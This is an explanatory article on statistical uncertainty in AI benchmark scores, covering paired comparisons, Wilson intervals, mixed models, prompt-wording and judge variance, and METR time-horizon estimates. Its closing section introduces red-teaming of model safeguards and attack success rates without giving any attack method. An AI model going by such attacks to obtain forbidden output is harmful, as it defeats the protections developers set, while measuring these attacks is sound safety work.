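The difference in scores depends only on the 14 questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each question can be given a value of +1 if only the first model was right, −1 if only the second was, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is again 4.0 points, but its standard error is only 1.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.7. If the benchmark was unusually easy or hard, that affected both models and largely cancels in the difference.

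If the two models' scores are equally variable, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which does not follow from the paper's own formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in model behaviour, reports Wang's finding that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. Pairing requires no extra runs, but an outsider can only do it if both developers publish their results for each question.

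Even with pairing, 198 questions are too few for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points between models that agree this closely. An evaluator would need about 340, or about 1,350 for a lead of 2 points.

### Few questions and scores near 100%

The paired interval just excludes zero, but it relies on a normal approximation, and the models differ on only 14 questions. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 3 would happen 5.7% of the time, which is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation like this is safer with so few questions.

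The approximation has a similar problem with single scores. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, its estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20), which is zero, so the interval has zero width. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. The formula estimates the spread from the score itself, so a lucky score near 100% also makes the interval too narrow.

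Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score reasonably likely. The test for each accuracy uses the spread which that accuracy implies, rather than the spread implied by the observed score.

| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 178 of 198 | 85.7% to 94.1% | 84.9% to 93.4% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
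| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the normal 95% interval contained the truth 92.5% of the time. It does worse near the ends of the scale, and a direct calculation gives coverage of about 88% for a true accuracy of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. For 19 correct answers out of 20, a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely runs from 76.2% to 98.8%, very close to Wilson's.

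Small benchmarks are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine-learning contests. Even in a large benchmark, a score can be based on only a few questions if people report it for a small subcategory.

### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues' main proposal is to analyse all the models' answers together, using a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Other sciences use GLMMs widely, but few AI evaluators do.

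The GLMM treats each answer as a coin toss in which model i has a probability pᵢⱼ of getting question j right. Adding to or subtracting from a probability can push it above 1 or below 0, so the GLMM works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6.

The log-odds are then set equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

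ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − bⱼ

A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (b = 0), a 55% chance on a hard question (b = 2), and an almost 99% chance on an easy one (b = −2).

The word "mixed" refers to treating each model's ability, a, as a fixed number to estimate and the difficulties, b, as random draws from a normal distribution. A computer estimates the abilities and the spread of the difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable.

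The last step is to convert ability back into accuracy, averaging over the distribution of difficulties. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the model in the example has a generalized accuracy of about 80%, even though it gets 90% on questions of average difficulty. Hard questions lower its accuracy much more than easy ones raise it, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages, but its intervals were narrower. The GLMM also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models found hard. NIST suggests that the models and people may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An unexpectedly difficult question may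 also have a mistake in its answer key, so evaluators can use the estimates to decide which questions to check first.

A GLMM can also separate variance between questions from variance between runs. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the models' answers were more consistent between runs, but their success varied more between questions. Adding questions is therefore the better way to make the penguin score more precise, whereas repeated runs would help more with "Formal Fallacies".

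The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. The simple version above assumes that question difficulties are normally distributed and independent of each other, and that a question that is hard for one model is equally hard for all the others, after allowing for their overall ability. The last assumption can't be quite right if one model is strong in chemistry and another in physics. Keller and colleagues found that the intervals were correct when the GLMM fitted the data, and the GLMM comes with some ways of checking the fit.

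A GLMM's results are also easy to misread. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used one to compare language models that had answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Four of them did not differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the paper retained the hypothesis of no difference. This does not show that the models are equally good, because a test with too few papers would give the same result. To show that two models are about equal, one has to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit.

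### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list each source of uncertainty and its size in a table called an uncertainty budget. So far the budget for a benchmark score has two entries, the choice of questions and the variation between runs. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also measured the effects of the prompt's wording and of the model that judges the answers.

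Messing collected 72,000 answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by giving GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 the same 200 questions in five wordings, at three temperatures, eight times each. Differences between questions, including differences in which questions each model found hard, accounted for about 70% of the variance of a single answer. Variation between repeated runs accounted for 20%, the effect of wording on particular questions for 8%, and the effect of wording on a model's overall results for only 2%.

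Those 2% matter far more in an average than in a single answer, because the other effects differ from question to question and partly cancel, while a wording that makes a model do worse overall affects every question. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, that Messing's formula yields from these figures for one model, one wording and one run.

| Source | 200 questions | 14,000 questions |
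|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Repeated runs, including numerical nondeterminism | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Wording, effect on particular questions | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Wording, effect on the whole test | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Judge model (none needed for multiple choice) | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The usual interval leaves out the effect of wording on the whole test. With 200 questions, it would be about ± 5 points, compared with ± 12 when that effect is included. With 14,000 questions, roughly the size of the full MMLU, it would be ± 0.6, compared with ± 11. Adding questions narrows the usual interval but hardly changes the real uncertainty, so the interval becomes more misleading as the test grows.

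In a simulation of this effect, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing made the effects of wording, temperature and judge equally large so that each would be visible. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but its percentages don't describe a typical benchmark.

The 5.4-point figure is also rough, because it comes from only five wordings and three models. Wording hardly affected two of the models, so the figure is too high for them and too low for the third. A language model wrote the rewordings, which may resemble each other more than wordings by different people would. Formatting can matter much more than wording. Messing cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

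Messing also compared ordinary standard errors with full ones on real data, and found the ordinary ones too small by 57% on MMLU, 43% on a safety benchmark and 41% on ratings of political ideology. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the average over all wordings, temperatures and models or judges in 80% of cases for safety and 49% for ideology. On MMLU, they contained each model's own average in 93% of cases. This test was lenient because the intervals were wide enough to allow for a different set of questions, but the averages came from the same questions as the intervals.

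Pairing two models on the same questions removes only part of the wording effect, because the effect cancels only when a wording changes both models' scores equally. In Messing's MMLU data, the part that differs between models had about three times the variance of the shared part, and would by itself give the difference between two models' scores a standard error of more than 6 points. The paired interval of 0.4 to 7.7 in the example above is valid only for the wording the evaluator used.

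An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty without collecting more answers by writing five wordings and assigning one at random to each of the 200 questions. The combined standard error then falls from 6.0 points to about 3.6. Asking every question in all five wordings reduces it to 3.3, while asking each question five times in the same wording, which takes just as many answers, only reduces it to 5.9. However, the new score may not be comparable with older ones from the standard wording, so it makes sense to report both scores for a while.

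### Judges and nondeterminism

The breakdown of variance by source changes when a language model grades the answers. Messing took 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate and had three models judge whether each was safe. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the judge's instructions for about 4%. With all three judges, the share of safe responses was 94.2% ± 2.8 points. Using only one judge would roughly double the variance and widen the interval to about ± 4 points.

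The 44% share for disagreement between judges depends heavily on whether it is calculated from probabilities or log-odds. Messing analysed probabilities directly, but the share was 87% in a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which uses log-odds. At a rate of 94%, small changes in probability correspond to large changes in log-odds. Disagreement between judges ranks first in both analyses, but neither percentage would carry over to a benchmark with a different failure rate. More capable judges don't necessarily agree more. On a smaller set of 24 items, the share was 24% for the original judges and 61% for three newer and stronger ones. Averaging over judges also can't correct a bias they all share.

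Numerical nondeterminism is the hardest part of the budget to quantify. GPUs can add numbers in a different order, and so round differently, depending on the hardware or how many requests they handle at once. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ too. Messing cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which these effects changed results by up to nine percentage points even at temperature zero.

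Nine points is the largest shift reported, so it would be a mistake to enter it in the budget as typical. Messing includes nondeterminism in the variation between runs, which works if the runs vary in the same way as ordinary use. If an evaluator does every run on one machine with identical settings, the runs may agree perfectly and still differ from another laboratory's results.

### What guidance asks for and what people report

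NIST published draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes the third stage, in which the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty. The draft names the same two sources of uncertainty as AI 800-3, the choice of questions and the variation between runs, and warns that the statistical analysis may not cover factors such as prompt format. It also asks evaluators to share data, consider publishing results for each question, and qualify their claims. Outsiders need the results for each question to make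 paired comparisons. The Princeton researchers want NIST to ask for worst-case results as well as averages.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, finished its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The document builds on AI 800-2 and is for independent evaluators. It recommends using a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough questions, and validating automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. But it covers only the first two of NIST's three stages and excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it and still publish a percentage with no estimate of its uncertainty. In February, the network had called uncertainty estimates "critical for statistical validity" in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*,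 a post by AISI, its British member institute.

Benchmark scores are still often reported as percentages with no measure of uncertainty. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Of the 13 widely used benchmarks and annotation studies that Messing examined, four benchmarks report intervals. These intervals account for the choice of items (or of votes, in one case) but not for prompt wording. A fifth benchmark, AILuminate, has a method for calculating bounds, but its public leaderboard shows only a grade.

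Meta was an exception among developers in 2024, when its report on the Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals for many benchmarks. Miller found that these intervals were probably too narrow for reading comprehension, where questions share a passage, and too wide for some tests with partial credit. Readers could still see from them that a small lead might be due to chance.

An interval also can't correct for a developer who tests many versions and publishes the best. Messing cites a study by Singh and colleagues that found Meta had tried 27 private variants of Llama 4 on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before launch. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above their true score, or about 4 points on a test with a standard error of 2.1 points. The remedy is to retest the winner on new questions, or at least to report how many versions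 were tested.

### Whether metrology fits AI

All of this assumes that methods from metrology suit AI, which some researchers doubt. A laboratory can compare a metal bar with a standard of known length, and the metre means the same everywhere. Reasoning ability has no agreed unit, and there is no reference model whose true ability is known. If there is no true value, it is unclear what an interval is supposed to contain.

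In a NIST post on measurement science, Keller and colleagues argue that metrology offers rigorous methods for using measured values and stating their uncertainty. But they acknowledge that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measures, which is accuracy on mathematics problems. The first open question they list is how to tell whether a test measures the intended concept.

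The objection is weakest for benchmark accuracy, which is a proportion and so needs no unit. Once someone has fixed the questions, answer key, prompt and settings, benchmark accuracy also has a definite value that repeated runs approach. The objection is stronger for generalized accuracy, because nobody has listed the population of similar questions, and strongest for ability, because its scale exists only within a statistical model.

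Metrologists also work with quantities defined by a procedure. The Rockwell hardness of a metal, for instance, depends on how deep a standard tip sinks into it under a standard load. Laboratories agree on hardness because they follow the same procedure and check their machines on reference blocks. Similarly, AI evaluators could first run an agreed open model, with fixed weights and settings, and compare their score with the published one. This would reveal differences in prompts, grading and hardware, though not whether the benchmark measures anything useful.

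The main alternative is psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational tests, which has long dealt with abilities that have no natural unit. Psychometricians infer ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, as Truong and Koyejo propose to do for AI. NIST's approach overlaps with psychometrics. The formula of ability minus difficulty is the Rasch model, a standard psychometric tool, and Messing's method of splitting up variance comes from a psychometric theory of the 1970s. NIST also draws on metrology, since its AI 800-2 draft bases its advice about uncertainty on an earlier NIST guide to the subject.

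Psychometric methods also have problems when applied to AI. A school exam may have thousands of test-takers who learned more or less separately, but NIST had 22 models, many of them probably trained on much of the same text. The question difficulties estimated from these models may not hold for the next generation. A model that has seen the questions in training will also appear more able than it is, and this may not be detectable from its answers alone.

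Neither approach can determine by calculation whether a test covers the right things. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that includes slurs but leaves out coded hate speech. Adding questions, wordings and judges would make its score more precise, but a company could still release a model that writes coded hate speech. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the questions with the harms that matter.

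## Time horizons and errors that multiply

Ability has no natural unit, so METR measures it by how long tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's paper "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" introduced the measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and frontier models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

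People use METR's chart of time horizons to judge both what current models can do and how fast models are improving. Some errors that make the chart useless for judging current abilities barely affect its estimate of the rate of improvement.

### From pass rates to a horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

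METR summarises each model's results with a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success are β × (ln h − ln t). This is the Rasch model's ability minus difficulty, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths.

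| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 9% |

The results are symmetrical around one hour, which is halfway between 30 minutes and 2 hours on a logarithmic scale, so h is one hour. The value of β that makes these results most probable is 1.09. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, the horizon is 60 minutes × (1/4)^(1/1.09), or about 17 minutes.

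### Why the errors are factors and not hours

The curve depends on task length only through the ratio t/h, so a change in success rates multiplies the horizon by some factor. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR's standard fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With this slope, if a model's success rate on tasks at its 50% horizon rises to 55%, the horizon becomes 1.4 times as long. That adds 12 minutes to a 30-minute horizon and almost 5 hours to a 12-hour one.

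Timing errors also grow in proportion to task length. Someone who works at half the usual speed takes ten extra minutes on a ten-minute task and ten extra hours on a ten-hour task. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four people's times reduces the first factor to about 1.7. Logarithmic error describes such mistakes well, while an error in hours is hard to interpret without knowing the horizon.

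### The lopsided interval for Claude Opus 4.6

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval extends 7 hours below the estimate of about 12 hours and 54 hours above it. Part of this asymmetry comes from expressing a multiplicative error in hours. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the interval would still be asymmetric, running from 5.3 to 27 hours.

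The rest comes from a shortage of hard tasks. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, so the interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. METR's suite had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. None was longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper limit extrapolates to tasks more than twice as long as any in the suite.

A rough calculation shows how little evidence the 19 long tasks provide. It assumes that they all take people 16 hours and uses Opus 4.6's slope. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then solve 46% of them, and one with a 66-hour horizon would solve 70%, a difference of fewer than five tasks.

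METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and fits a new curve each time. If a draw leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, few failures remain to bring the curve below 50%, so the estimated horizon becomes very long. The lower limit is more certain because the suite has more tasks of a few hours or less.

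This problem was visible before Opus 4.6. According to *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where that year's leading models had their horizons. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, which suggests those intervals were about the right width. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

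Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive, and the lengths of such tasks are more likely to be estimated than measured. Cotra also questions whether a very long task is really a single task. Most software projects that take many months can be split into pieces that take a few weeks, so an agent that reliably completes the pieces might make steady progress on projects of any size.

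### How the fit can penalise better results

The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimated time horizon most for the strongest models, because few long tasks constrain the curve. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

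METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

A mistake in METR's program had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

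METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems on which it did very well. These figures are all within the original interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, which seems right given how few long tasks there are.

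### Equal factors are not equal gains

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, so an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether the two increases are equally hard to achieve, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks.

METR fits its curve by assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with one that can bend but never slope downwards, and that is the same for every AI. Their line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task in this suite is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, so a slight improvement can raise an AI's time horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5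 hours requires a much larger improvement.

The fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the line, and lets tasks from the same family be harder or easier together. It also allows repeated attempts at a task to have similar results. If attempts were independent, about 60% of AI-task pairs would have the same result on every attempt. The actual share is 83%, so the eighth attempt at a task adds much less information than the first.

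A more flexible model nearly always fits the data used to build it, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks not used to fit them. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group in turn, using models fitted to the other four. They used four scores, including the Brier score, and three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 comparisons. Two of the scores measure the accuracy of the horizons directly. At the 50% horizon, a failure on a shorter task counts as much against the model as a success on a longer one, but at the 80% horizon, the failure counts four times as much.

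Both new models had better average scores than METR's method in all 12 comparisons. The test was fair because Nguyen and Fithian used a version of METR's method with the same β for every AI, which METR had found to predict better than its standard version. But the improvement is concentrated in AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, all the curves nearly coincide. The correction therefore matters when comparing past gains with recent ones, but it barely affects estimates of current horizons.

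The fuller model also estimates each AI's ability as a unitless number. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to minutes, and the rescaled values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of human time.

A straight line on a time-horizon chart does not prove steady progress. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. The time humans take to do a task has a true zero, but twice the horizon does not imply twice the ability, just as twice the benchmark score does not. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than those in the suite could have their own flat or steep stretches.

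### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human times as exact in its published intervals. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, included the uncertainty in those times. The intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A systematic error is more serious. If everyone METR timed was slower than typical experts by about the usual difference between two people, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours should be about 5. METR's interval does not cover this error, because the bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps each one's recorded time.

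Such an error is plausible. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a normal job, because the people it hires are unfamiliar with the project. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) added that engineers at leading AI companies would be faster than its contractors.

A shared error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the slope of the trend. A factor of 2.3 adds ln 2.3 to the logarithm of every model's horizon, which moves the whole line up. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. The table shows both kinds of error for four invented models released seven months apart.

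| Months since the first model | True horizon | All times 2.3 times too long | Error grows from none at 1 hour to 2.3 times at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 9.2 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 18.4 hours | 18.4 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5 months |

An error that grows with task length distorts the trend less when it is spread over a wider range of lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, and if the same error built up evenly over that whole range, the doubling time would be only 8% too short. The long-run trend is therefore robust, but the recent acceleration is not. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in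 2025. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope. The public data can't rule this out.

Some known errors push horizon estimates in opposite directions. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But when someone gives up after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than six hours, and counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Random timing errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

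In other fields too, the measured horizon depends on whose times are used. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted METR's curve to results on 50 mathematical programming problems. The best models had horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, with a doubling time of about 75 days. For the human times, Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers of each problem, because people who solved it later may have started later. If ordinary strong solvers took three times as long on every problem, using their times would triple the horizons without changing the doubling time.

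An error in the level matters even to a forecaster who only extends the trend. If horizons double every seven months, an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months. That is small in a forecast for the 2030s, but the same error matters much more to a company deciding whether it can hand over a six-hour task today.

### What success rate to require

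The appropriate success rate depends on how much a failure costs compared with how much a success saves. Suppose a successful attempt saves a company S, and a failed one costs it L in checking and repairs. Delegating the task saves money on average if the chance of success is greater than L/(L + S). This threshold is 50% if a failure costs as much as a success saves, 80% if it costs four times as much, and 98% if it costs 49 times as much.

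METR uses 50% mainly because a few broken tasks or unlucky failures have little effect on the estimate near the middle of the curve. A 50% success rate can also be useful in practice when results are easy to check, as with code that has good automatic tests. It is less useful if the plan is to retry after a failure, because retrying helps only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

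An 80% threshold is closer to what most people would want before delegating work, and it gives much shorter horizons. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at the time (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon became about five times as long and the 80% horizon less than three times as long, though METR revised its suite and its program in between. METR says the long-run trends at the two thresholds are very similar.

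The 80% horizon is also a weaker measurement than it looks. METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks also affect the 80% horizon. Improving on tasks that a model usually fails can therefore lower its 80% horizon. METR describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model allows for this variation, and its curves for the strongest AIs are close to METR's. Most of METR's own alternative fits gave longer 80% horizons. So a tenfold overestimate seems unlikely for recent AIs, but the disagreement shows that the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

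Some work needs a success rate above 80%. METR notes that tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot may not be worth automating at success rates below 98%. The table extends two curves for a model with Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The second is an alternative that Holmes and Schmitt tested, in which the model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work.

| Required success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant risk of a fatal mistake |
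|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The constant-risk curve probably overstates the 80% horizon, since even METR's most favourable alternatives only doubled the standard figure. At 99%, the two curves differ by a factor of about 30, and METR doesn't have the data to tell which is closer. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

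Another proposal is to set the required success rate at whatever people achieve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The idea is attractive because an employer choosing between a person and an AI does not need either to be perfect. But METR's participants often failed for irrelevant reasons, which makes people look less reliable than they are at work. The horizon is also the point where the success curves for the model and the participants cross, and because both curves slope gently, a slight shift in either can move that point a long way.

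### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found models weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Progress remained fast on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

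Figures from inside the companies look very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from the same week, describes how coding agents speed up the company's research. The agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied greatly with the type of work. It was 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for complex coding of the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

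Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam puts the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours by METR's measure. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes).

The factor of 133 exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, and it describes the best models available rather than the ones OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam matches the models, the factors fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Both gaps are still very large, and no reasonable choice of curve would remove them.

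The choice of threshold doesn't explain the gap either, because Naam compares 80% horizons with each other. It does explain why OpenAI's own figures seem so far apart. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, a logistic curve through both has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and almost the same slope as Opus 4.6's. In both cases, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Someone who quotes a benchmark's 50% horizon as the length of task that is safe to delegate therefore makes two errors that multiply, one from the threshold and one from the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones.

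Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. A researcher's request to an agent may be vague or depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests.

Some internal tasks may also be impossible, which lowers the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If 15% of the tasks at every length can't be done, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With Opus 4.6's curve, the 80% horizon would fall from 70 minutes to 7, and the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 6.6. A company that publishes an 80% horizon should therefore check a sample of the failures to see how many of the tasks a person could have completed.

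An earlier OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and the slope estimated above would still complete about one in five tasks that take three working days, so the announcement can be accurate even if the system's 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

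## Attack success rates in tests of safeguards

Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. In red teaming, testers try to obtain the forbidden output anyway. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets (individual forbidden requests), for which they obtained forbidden output. Testers often publish this rate without explaining what they counted.

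Researchers use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these claims don't follow from the rates.

### Two conditions for a comparison

A published attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as forbidden output, which population of requests the targets represent, and what the testers may do. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies comparing these rates often compare different quantities. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would be worthless for the same reason, however many patients took part.

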